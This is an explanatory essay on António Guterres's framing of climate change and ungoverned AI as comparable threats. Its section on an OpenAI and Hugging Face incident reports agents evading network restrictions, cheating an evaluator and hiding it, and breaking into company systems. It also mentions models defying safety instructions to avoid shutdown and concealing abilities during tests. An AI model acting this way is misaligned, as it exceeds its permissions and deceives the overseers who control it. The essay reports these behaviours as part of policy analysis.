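# António Guterres's pairing of climate change and ungoverned AI as global threats

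## What Guterres said about climate and AI, 2023 to 2026

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has been Secretary-General of the United Nations since January 2017. Since 2023 he has repeatedly named climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) together, as existential threats that no country can meet alone and that governments are failing to meet jointly. He objects to ungoverned AI, meaning AI that companies and states develop and deploy without agreed public rules or oversight. He has never asked for the technology to stop, and most of his speeches on it also praise its uses in medicine, farming and education. His wording has changed from year to year.

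As the UN's chief administrative officer under its Charter, the Secretary-General can convene governments, appoint advisers, bring a threat to peace before the Security Council and argue in public, but cannot bind states. When Guterres backed the idea of an international AI authority in June 2023, he added that he could create one only in partnership with member states, as Ghana News Agency reported in *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*. His second five-year term ends on 31 December 2026. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) describes how major powers increasingly bypassed the UN during his tenure and Washington slashed its funding, which left the office even more reliant on persuasion.

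Climate change, the other half of the pairing, already has its own institutions, known together as the climate regime. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published climate research for governments. The UN climate convention of 1992 aims to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, and its parties meet each year to negotiate. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and if possible to 1.5°C, and each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions.

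### From a list of crises to a pair of threats

Guterres made an early version of the pairing two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly, September 20, 2022*, he listed the climate emergency and the lack of guardrails around new technologies as crises, along with the war in Ukraine and the finances of developing countries. The technologies he named included gene editing, neurotechnology, cryptocurrencies, social media and AI, which he warned could compromise the media and democracy.

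AI had become more prominent by the next September. In *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly* (2023), delivered on 19 September, Guterres spoke of "a host of existential threats – from the climate crisis to disruptive technologies". The phrase puts climate and technology at two ends of a range and does not mention AI by name. He then discussed the two subjects separately. In a long passage on climate, he described it as "the most immediate threat to our future" and demanded an end to coal by 2030 in the rich countries of the OECD and by 2040 elsewhere, a price on carbon, and delivery of the $100 billion in climate finance that developed countries had promised.

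Guterres discussed AI in other parts of the speech. In the part on peace, he asked for new governance frameworks for emerging threats, including AI and weapons that function without human control. In the part on human rights, which he delivered partly in Spanish, he warned that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and sound on request) might lead people into "more danger than we can control", according to the United Nations' English text of the *Address to the General Assembly* (2023). He immediately added that many of the dangers of digital technology had already arrived, and named AI-amplified disinformation, mass surveillance and the digital divide. He proposed no targets for AI. He asked for a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that would involve governments, companies and civil society, and announced an advisory body that would make recommendations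 by the end of the year.

Four months later, Guterres presented the two threats as a pair at the World Economic Forum, the yearly gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. In *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*, he told his audience on 17 January 2024 that the world seemed "powerless to act together" against two "serious, even existential" dangers, "runaway" climate chaos and the "runaway" development of AI without guardrails. He said that governments, the media and the leaders at Davos discussed both exhaustively but still had no "effective global strategy to deal with either". The simple reason, he said, was that geopolitical divides were preventing countries from coming together around global solutions.

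But a few lines earlier in the address, Guterres had accused the US fossil fuel industry of a multi-million-dollar campaign to keep oil and gas flowing, and some powerful technology companies of pursuing profit with a clear disregard for human rights and privacy. Neither complaint concerns rivalry between states. He also gave different kinds of evidence for the two dangers. For climate he cited measurements and a projection: Swiss glaciers that had lost a tenth of their volume in two years, the hottest year on record, and a three-degree rise to come. For AI he cited a warning from the International Monetary Fund that it would probably worsen inequality, and made a general statement that every new version of generative AI raised the risk of "serious unintended consequences".

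Guterres made his fullest statement of the pairing at Davos a year later. In *Davos 2025*, Guterres (2025) began with the Cold War and the fear of nuclear annihilation, then said that nuclear weapons were no longer the only existential threat. He named "two new and profound threats", the climate crisis and the "ungoverned expansion" of AI, and warned that they could "upend life as we know it".

Researchers who study catastrophic risk usually reserve the word "existential" for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Upending life as we know it is a much lower bar, and the AI dangers that Guterres listed in 2025 mostly meet only that one: deception, disrupted labour markets, lost trust in institutions, chilling effects on the battlefield and deeper inequality. But he mentioned nuclear annihilation before climate change and AI, and because it comes far closer to the strict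 sense, it makes the other two sound graver. He knew the strict claim about AI. In June 2023 he had told reporters that scientists and experts were declaring AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world had to take their warnings seriously. However, he presented this as their judgment, and he did not argue for it at Davos.

The word "ungoverned" has no counterpart on the climate side. Warming continues until emissions fall far enough, whatever governments have signed. Guterres described AI as a threat so long as nobody governs it, which makes governance the cure almost by definition and leaves the kind of governance to be argued over. His own answer in 2025 was the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states had adopted in September 2024 and which provided for an international scientific panel on AI and a periodic global dialogue. On climate, he asked governments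 to do better under an agreement they already had, by producing new national plans in line with the 1.5°C limit.

### From two threats to tests of power

Guterres did not always pair climate change with AI. In *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate* in September 2025, he set the General Assembly five choices, with climate justice third and technology fourth. He described powerful new technologies as "largely ungoverned", called for "universal guardrails and common standards", and welcomed the Assembly's decision a month earlier to establish the scientific panel and an annual dialogue. Guterres (2026) separated the two subjects further in *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly* that January. He used AI as an example of what happens when a few companies hold too much power. He discussed climate under the heading of peace with nature and conceded that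 a temporary overshoot of 1.5°C was now inevitable. He did not call either danger existential in these two speeches.

Meanwhile, Guterres had begun to treat AI as adding to the climate problem, and not only as a separate danger that the same governments fail to control. In the September 2025 address he said that AI tools can drain energy and strain ecosystems. In July 2026, when he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, he urged the major AI companies to disclose their full environmental footprint and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026).

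Guterres returned to existential language in his last autumn in office and added a third threat. At a press conference on 16 September 2026 he named "three existential threats", which Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) lists as runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Including inequality makes it even harder to read his use of "existential" in the strict sense, since inequality is not usually considered a danger to the survival of the species. Nearly half of his remarks that day concerned AI. He argued that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if only a few countries observed them, and warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

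Six days later, in his final address to the General Assembly, Guterres presented the threats differently. ABC News, in *UN chief says power has polarized the world and urges leaders* (2026), reports "four great tests of power": power over war and peace, the power that fuels climate chaos, the power that AI unleashes, and the power that concentrates wealth. He now described climate change as an imbalance between generations, "one generation consuming the future of the next", and AI as part of a transfer of power from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals, and from humans to machines. The danger, he said, was "technology without accountability". In this version, the two threats share more than deadlock among states, because in both cases the people who make the decisions do not answer to the people who will live with the results. This arguably explains his own examples better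 than the account he had called simple in 2024.

He was also more specific about AI than before. Slodkowski quotes him as saying that the countries leading in the technology should tell one another about new safety risks, work together on testing their systems, and "work towards common safeguards". He also asked leaders to advance the conditions for "the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a multilateral framework for managing its risks. Mahmud (2026), in *Guterres Warns World Faces Four Defining Tests of Power*, reports that he called for *binding* international cooperation on AI governance. The sentences Slodkowski quotes are softer, and the two requests closest to common rules both use the phrase "work towards".

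### Did Guterres propose an IPCC for AI?

Guterres's remarks on AI went beyond calling for a counterpart to climate institutions such as the IPCC, and in places they pointed to a different model altogether. Because he named AI alongside climate change, the narrower reading is natural, and some contemporary accounts adopted it. A summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN secretary general says malicious use of AI could cause horrific damage* describes him as calling for a new UN entity "along the lines of" the IPCC.

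Guterres first paired the two threats at Davos in 2024. His example of success was Cold War arms control and the nuclear hotlines, which made rival powers more predictable to one another. He did not mention the IPCC. He used the Cold War example again in September 2026, when he urged AI rivals to come together as the Cold War rivals had "to manage shared existential risks".

In September 2023, Guterres told the General Assembly that some "have called for consideration" of a new global entity on AI, and he gave three examples that might inspire one, including the IPCC. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards for air travel. The IPCC tells governments what the research shows and leaves the decisions to them. Guterres did not choose among the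 three, and said that the UN stood ready to host discussions, "depending on the decisions of Member States".

Two months earlier, on 18 July 2023, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI, he had been warmer towards the idea of a new UN entity. In the United Nations' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart*, he himself welcomes the calls "from some Member States" for such an entity, then cites the same three models. Part of the job he described resembles the IPCC's, since the entity would gather expertise and make it available to the international community. But it would also "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", according to The Business Standard's *UN chief warns of risks of artificial intelligence*. The IPCC does not administer such mechanisms, so an entity with those duties would be closer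 to the nuclear agency.

The nuclear agency is also the only model that Guterres endorsed by itself. On 12 June 2023 he told reporters that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by it, according to Creamer Media's *UN chief Guterres backs proposal to form watchdog to monitor AI* (2023). AI executives had proposed the agency, according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). So in one summer he went from favouring a single model, to welcoming calls for a body based on any of three, to reporting that some people had asked for such a body. He may have cooled on the idea, or he may have been leaving room for undecided governments.

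Member states eventually agreed to create a panel of experts, an option at the IPCC end of the range, and Guterres supported it warmly. In September 2025 he praised the panel and the dialogue for "connecting science with policy", again without naming the IPCC. It is fair to infer from what he backed that he wanted something like the climate regime's science for AI, but this was never his only proposal, nor the one he stated most directly.

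### Three claims

Read together, the speeches contain three claims, and any of them could be wrong while the others hold.

The first claim is that climate change and ungoverned AI are comparable dangers, both grave enough to rank with nuclear weapons. Its main source is Guterres's 2025 Davos address, and its meaning depends largely on whether "existential" is read in the broad or the strict sense.

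Guterres also attributes both climate change and ungoverned AI to the same failure of cooperation. He said this most plainly at Davos in 2024, when he blamed geopolitical divides for the lack of an effective strategy on either. His complaints about oil and technology companies suggest a further cause.

The third claim is that AI needs shared science and universal institutions like those governments built for climate. Guterres called for both many times, but he mentioned climate as a model only in passing, alongside two other models. This claim therefore depends more on his readers' interpretation than the other claims do.

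## Whether the two threats are comparable

Which threat is greater depends on what "existential" means. The evidence is much stronger for climate change if the word means upending lives. If it means extinction or permanent ruin, the best-known estimate puts the risk from AI far higher, although any estimate for AI rests on little evidence.

### The broad sense

Climate change arguably meets the broad test already. The IPCC's 2023 synthesis report found that the Earth's surface was 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900, and that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people live in conditions that make them highly vulnerable. In the decade to 2020, floods, droughts and storms killed people in the most vulnerable regions at fifteen times the rate in the least vulnerable regions. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels. In November 2025 the UN Environment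 Programme calculated that policies then in force would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century.

Most of the AI harms that Guterres listed at Davos are also threats in the broad sense, and the evidence for them is uneven. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reviewed that evidence in its first report that July. For deception and abuse, its 40 experts cited specific counts: more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, and 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries within a year. Studies of AI's effect on jobs conflict. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect, and the experts concluded that research does not yet allow a clear answer. The harms are serious, but the claim that AI could upend life as a whole still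 rests mainly on expectations about where the technology is heading.

At the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres warned that AI systems were no longer "tools awaiting instruction" and that people now alive may be the last generation able to set the terms on which humans and machines coexist, L'Orient Today reported. By September he was also naming loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. But he had said in Geneva that his greatest concern was still military AI, above all weapons that select and kill people without human judgment. The UN's scientific assessment leaves out military AI because the General Assembly has confined the Scientific Panel to non-military uses.

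### The strict sense

Few climate scientists expect warming to end humanity. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had hardly examined the possibility, and that warming above 3°C was understudied relative to its likelihood. They proposed a research programme on famine, extreme weather, conflict and insect-borne disease, and especially on how one of these might set off another, since a society that could survive each shock alone might fail under several in a row. Their argument is a reason to distrust very low estimates of the risk of extinction, but they gave no estimate of their own.

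In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. His AI estimate assumes a roughly even chance that systems able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive in that time, which implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if they do. Ord found no known mechanism by which warming would make the whole planet uninhabitable, and his climate estimate largely reflects what science may have missed.

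These are one philosopher's judgements, and Ord warned that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If both are wrong by that much in the directions that bring them closest together, the AI risk falls to 1 in 30 and the climate risk rises to 3 in 1,000, which still leaves AI about eleven times as dangerous. A mistake in the reasoning about AI itself would overturn this ranking, and experts disagree widely about that reasoning.

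Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on how they worded the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions about nearer events, gave 0.38%. Months of argument between the two groups did little to close the gap. Neither study produced a matching figure for climate change, so neither confirms Ord's ratio of a hundred to one.

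The Scientific Panel gave no probability in July 2026. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said more starkly in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) that as capabilities grow, science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is little evidence of how large a risk is, and scientists cannot guarantee that warming will stay clear of Kemp's extreme cases either.

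### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Evidence from outside the laboratory came in the summer of 2026. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own, using software tools) in cybersecurity. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

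METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seemed, for the mundane purpose of learning how the test was scored. The known damage was modest. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

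The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. In the accompanying release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long expected people to lose control of an AI system if its goals conflicted with theirs, it could act on those goals, and nothing around it stopped it. He said all three conditions had now been present at once outside the laboratory. But the brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The experts added that this uncertainty is not evidence that such systems will stay controllable, and that halting these agents does not show that people could halt more capable ones.

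The incident is therefore evidence that the mechanism for an existential threat, in the strict sense, exists. It is much weaker evidence of how far loss of control could go, because people did stop the agents. It gives those who already thought loss of control plausible good reason to think it more so, but little reason for anyone who doubted that it could ever become irreversible to reconsider.

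Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Scientific Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and so drew attention away from holding companies liable. Their argument has some merit, and the experts partly conceded it when they called the neglect of basic cybersecurity practice the "default interpretation" of what happened. But poor oversight and misalignment are compatible explanations. Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. If Tucker and colleagues are right, ungoverned AI looks less like climate change and more like a familiar industrial hazard, for which governments already have remedies.

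### Causes, measures and remedies

The causes of climate change are well understood. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and the warming depends on the total released so far. The IPCC's best estimate, from 2021, is that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. A tonne has the same effect wherever it comes from, so governments have a common unit and can calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes a given temperature. The remedy is also known, because warming roughly stops once net emissions of carbon dioxide reach zero.

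Nobody has found a comparable relation for AI. The hazard comes from products whose abilities change within months. One study the Scientific Panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A risk assessment may therefore describe a model that its maker has already replaced.

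The measurements of AI are also in doubt. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of them, so those tests no longer distinguish between capable models. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and could hide their dangerous abilities, a problem that temperature measurements don't have. AI companies also design most of the safety tests on their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share. Governments could not set a limit for AI like the 1.5°C limit for warming, because they have no agreed quantity to limit.

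In May 2023, days after announcing his departure from Google's parent company, Alphabet, Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that he did not want to devalue climate change, but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, said that with climate change "you just stop burning carbon" and things will eventually be okay, whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

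Hinton's comparison is uneven because he judged the climate remedy by whether it would work and the AI remedy by whether anyone would adopt it. The instruction to stop building more powerful AI systems is as simple as the instruction to stop burning carbon, but in the same interview he called even a pause in research "utterly unrealistic". An immediate end to burning carbon is unrealistic too, and it would not make everything okay, since seas would go on rising for centuries.

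A better version of his point is that a country can replace a coal plant with wind or solar power and still have electricity, but no one yet knows how to build a highly capable agent that provides the same service without the problem of control. The Scientific Panel's list of unsolved problems includes ensuring that agents behave as intended, do not deceive their evaluators and remain controllable as their abilities grow. Governments have a remedy for climate change and mostly lack the will to apply it, but for AI they also lack part of the remedy.

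A defender of the pairing can reply that both threats require action before the evidence is complete. The Scientific Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may be too late to act by the time they have it. Guterres accordingly told governments in July 2026 "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Climate policy offers a precedent for acting before the science is certain. In 1990 the IPCC thought scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in the temperature record. Governments signed the climate convention two years later anyway, and wrote into it that lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage.

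Governments knew in 1992 that lower emissions would mean less warming, whatever the exact sensitivity of the climate. With AI, it is also unclear which measures work. The Scientific Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. The climate precedent is therefore a reason to act early on AI, but it gives little help in choosing what to do. At most, it is a reason to prefer measures that would be useful under most assumptions, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders test models.

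### How survey respondents rank the two

Two large surveys asked people in government, business, universities and civil society about both threats. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on responses about 33 risks, collected from the Forum's network in August and September 2025. The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), which has a preface by Guterres, draws on responses about 28 risks from more than 1,100 people in 136 countries.

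| Survey | Question | Time horizon | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Which one risk is most likely to cause a material global crisis? (1,302 respondents) | 2026 | Extreme weather: 3rd, chosen by 8% | Adverse outcomes of AI: 8th, chosen by 4% |
| World Economic Forum | How severe would the impact be, from 1 to 7? (1,105 respondents) | Two years | Extreme weather: 4th | Adverse outcomes of AI: 30th |
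| World Economic Forum | The same | Ten years | Extreme weather: 1st | Adverse outcomes of AI: 5th |
| United Nations | How likely and how severe is the risk? (combined score) | Timing asked separately, up to 2050 | Climate change inaction: 1st | AI and frontier technologies: 17th |

Climate places above AI in every ranking, but the gap depends heavily on the time horizon. The World Economic Forum notes that AI climbs 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, the largest rise among the 33 risks. About 70% of the UN's respondents thought climate inaction was already doing significant harm to a substantial part of humanity, while 42% expected such harm from AI and other frontier technologies between 2025 and 2031. AI reached the top ten in two regions, one covering North Africa and Western Asia and the other Eastern and South-Eastern Asia.

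The rankings depend partly on how the organisers drew up their lists. The Forum divides climate among several entries, so extreme weather comes first on the ten-year list and "critical change to Earth systems" third. The Forum also suggests that AI's low place on the two-year list may partly reflect respondents who counted its dangers under other headings, such as misinformation, which came second. The UN asked about *inaction* on climate, a failure of policy, but about the negative outcomes of AI, which it combined with other technologies. The UN's scores are also closer than the ranks suggest, at 37.2 for climate inaction and 31.0 for AI on a list that runs down to 23.4.

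Neither survey can show how probable or how bad either danger is. According to the World Economic Forum's appendix on method, its severity scale covers effects on populations, the economy and natural resources, and stops at 7. A respondent who feared a severe recession and one who feared extinction could both give the top score. The surveys are therefore relevant to the broad sense of "existential" but hardly at all to the strict one. Both also predate the Hugging Face incident. They do show that the people Guterres most needs to persuade had not rated AI on a level with climate change as a near-term danger.

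### AI's own effect on the climate

The two threats are also physically linked through data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that this would double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The total is still small relative to world demand; the agency had estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. These figures suggest that AI makes the climate problem somewhat harder but is far from a main cause of it.

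How much carbon this electricity adds depends on how utilities generate it, which is why Guterres has called on companies to run every data centre on renewable power by 2030. That would be difficult because consumption is projected to double, so companies would have to find clean power within four years for their existing centres and for roughly the same amount of new consumption. Renewable power would also leave AI's other environmental damage in place, which the Scientific Panel says includes water use, pressure on critical minerals and electronic waste. The Panel adds that standardised measurement and reporting across the full life cycle is still lacking. Guterres has also asked companies to disclose their full footprint, which would help to fill that gap.

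AI also helps people cope with a changing climate. AI-based monitoring systems track food security in more than 90 countries, and some governments and aid agencies now release cash or food when a drought forecast crosses a set threshold, before the harvest fails. The Scientific Panel cites evidence from 12 countries that households helped this way ate more varied diets, skipped fewer meals and sold fewer of their possessions. Such systems reduce the harm from warming but do not slow it. Most of the agricultural gains the Panel reports come from AI built for a specific task, which it considers easier to govern in high-stakes uses than general-purpose models. A government could therefore expand these uses while strictly limiting the autonomous agents that raise the problem of control.

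## Whether the same failure of cooperation lies behind both

At Davos in 2024, Guterres said that neither climate change nor AI had an effective global strategy, and that geopolitical divides were the reason. He was right that both lacked one, but the failures differed. Nearly every government had signed up to act on climate and then done too little, whereas governments had agreed to almost nothing binding on AI. Rivalry between states explains the lack of binding AI rules better than it explains weak action on climate, and even on AI it is only part of the cause.

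### What governments had agreed

By 2024 almost every state belonged to both the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. The agreement requires each country to renew its national plan every five years and report on progress, but sets no penalty for a weak plan or a missed target.

The Paris Agreement has had mixed results. When governments adopted it in 2015, projections pointed to 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century, according to the UN Environment Programme's annual stocktaking, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition projects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The agreement does not account for all of the improvement, because solar and wind power spread faster than even optimists had forecast.

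These two figures also show that weak promises are a larger part of the problem than broken ones. If every country kept its word, projected warming would fall by only 0.2°C and would still be more than half a degree above the 2°C that countries promised in the agreement to stay well below.

Global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to UNEP's summary of the 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year over the past decade, about half the earlier rate. In that decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 added 7.2 billion.

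The world will probably cross 1.5°C within the next few years, according to WRI's *Statement* (2026) on an earlier UNEP report. Warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C on the best path UNEP still considers possible, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%. The shortfall in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of current global emissions. It would be 6 billion tonnes even for the easier goal of staying below 2°C. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries failed to agree on a proposed "pact" at the annual climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026.

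AI had no comparable treaty in January 2024. The closest to a universal agreement was a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states had adopted in 2021. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no duties. The G7 countries had a voluntary code for developers. China had binding rules for generative AI offered to its public, and EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

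By December 2026 more AI rules were binding, but each still covered only part of the field. The EU's act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these companies since August 2026. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A Council of Europe treaty, open for signature since 2024, binds only the states that ratify it and lets them exempt national security. No treaty commits both the United States and China to common rules for developing AI.

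### Geopolitics, industry and the United States

In the same Davos speech, Guterres said he was outraged that so many countries and companies were pursuing narrow interests. His complaints about the fossil fuel lobby and about technology firms that put profit first fit this second explanation, which does not depend on rivalry between states. The United States has turned away from common action on both issues, so its conduct is a test of the two explanations.

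The reported withdrawals from the climate regime are real but at different stages. The US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the formal notice to the treaty's parties (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The United States gave notice of leaving the convention on 27 February, and its exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). Until then it remains a party, though it sent no official delegation to Antalya.

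Geopolitical divides explain this record poorly. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Its rivalry with China continued throughout, while each reversal followed a change of president. At Antalya, US lawmakers, governors and former officials, encouraged by Democratic victories in November's congressional elections, promised that the country would return "with humility", according to *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026). The White House's reasons for leaving were also mainly domestic: it said the agreement had wasted taxpayers' money and stifled growth, according to E&E News' *So long, Paris* (2026).

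Rivalry matters more directly in AI. On 22 September 2026, less than an hour after Guterres's farewell address, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026), he said that whoever masters the technology first wins and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. He had already said that doubts about AI development would benefit China.

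Trump also linked the two threats, saying that the people now warning that AI would kill everyone were "the very same people" who had said global warming would do so within 12 years. Borenstein (2026) points out in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the 2018 UN report Trump was referring to said a lasting breach of 1.5°C might be 12 years away and did not predict that everyone would die. The people warning about AI are also different people. They include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had recently called for more regulation of AI and a slower pace. Even if climate scientists had been wrong, that would not be evidence that AI engineers are wrong too.

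A more serious American case against central control does not depend on denying the dangers. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reports that a White House fact sheet on the withdrawals objected to "global governance" that conflicts with US sovereignty and economic strength. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. On this view, national governments answer to voters and can correct a bad rule, while an international body is remote and could hold back the leading countries.

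This objection is reasonable against a world AI regulator but much weaker against what Guterres was asking for by September 2026, which did not require a central authority. Two days after Trump said existing US guardrails were enough, Guterres replied that governments could not ignore concerns from people "on the front lines" of AI and that their first responsibility was to protect their citizens. But he asked the leading countries only for contact, exchange of information and "some common guardrails", according to Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*.

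Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that both men unhelpfully reduced the issue, one to a science-fiction film and the other to a "nonissue". He said the useful debate is over which mechanisms provide control.

Washington also accepts some controls on AI. At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, an Al Jazeera reporter noted that the US government had taken away two advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had just reinstated them. The government evidently has the power to act against its own companies. Several of the leading developers are American and compete mainly with one another, so Washington could bind them all to the same rules without China's consent. Fear of falling behind China and the money at stake both make it less willing to do so.

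The commercial obstacles also differ. An oil company loses sales under any climate policy that works. An AI company could accept a costly safety rule as long as its competitors had to obey it too, which may be why some AI company leaders ask for one. They give up little by asking until their company has to accept a particular law, but their requests suggest that part of the AI industry could tolerate effective rules, unlike most of the fossil fuel industry.

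### Free riding and racing

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but the benefit spreads across the world. If it would suffer 2% of global climate damage, it receives only about 2% of the benefit of its own cuts. It is better off if it lets others make the cuts and still gets the cooler climate. Economists call this free riding.

An AI developer that slows down to test its systems may lose customers, investors or a military advantage to rivals that carry on, so each rival's restraint can make it more rewarding to press ahead. By contrast, a country that burns coal gains much less when its neighbour builds wind farms.

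In one respect, though, AI should be the easier problem, because a catastrophe would hit the developer that caused it along with everyone else. That gives each developer a reason for caution that most emitters lack. If all developers would rather go slowly together than race, and fear only that others will cheat, reliable inspection might be enough to sustain an agreement. Inspection alone is not enough for emissions, because a free rider still gains by defecting when everyone else complies. It will not be enough for AI either if developers expect the winner of the race to gain a decisive and lasting advantage.

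Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams can skimp on safety to finish first, and having more teams or greater enmity between them can raise the danger. More information about how capable each team is can also raise it, because a team that knows its rivals are close takes more risks. Governments that follow Guterres's advice to share information would therefore do well to share what they learn about hazards but be more careful about revealing who is ahead.

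An example with invented numbers shows how much a single holdout matters. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Suppose also that ten countries each emit one unit of carbon dioxide.

| What happens | Yearly chance of an AI catastrophe | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|
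| Nobody acts | 9.6% | 10 units |
| Nine cut by 90%, the tenth stays the same | 1.9% | 1.9 units |
| Nine cut by 90%, the tenth increases tenfold | 10.8% | 10.9 units |
| All ten cut by 90% | 1.0% | 1 unit |

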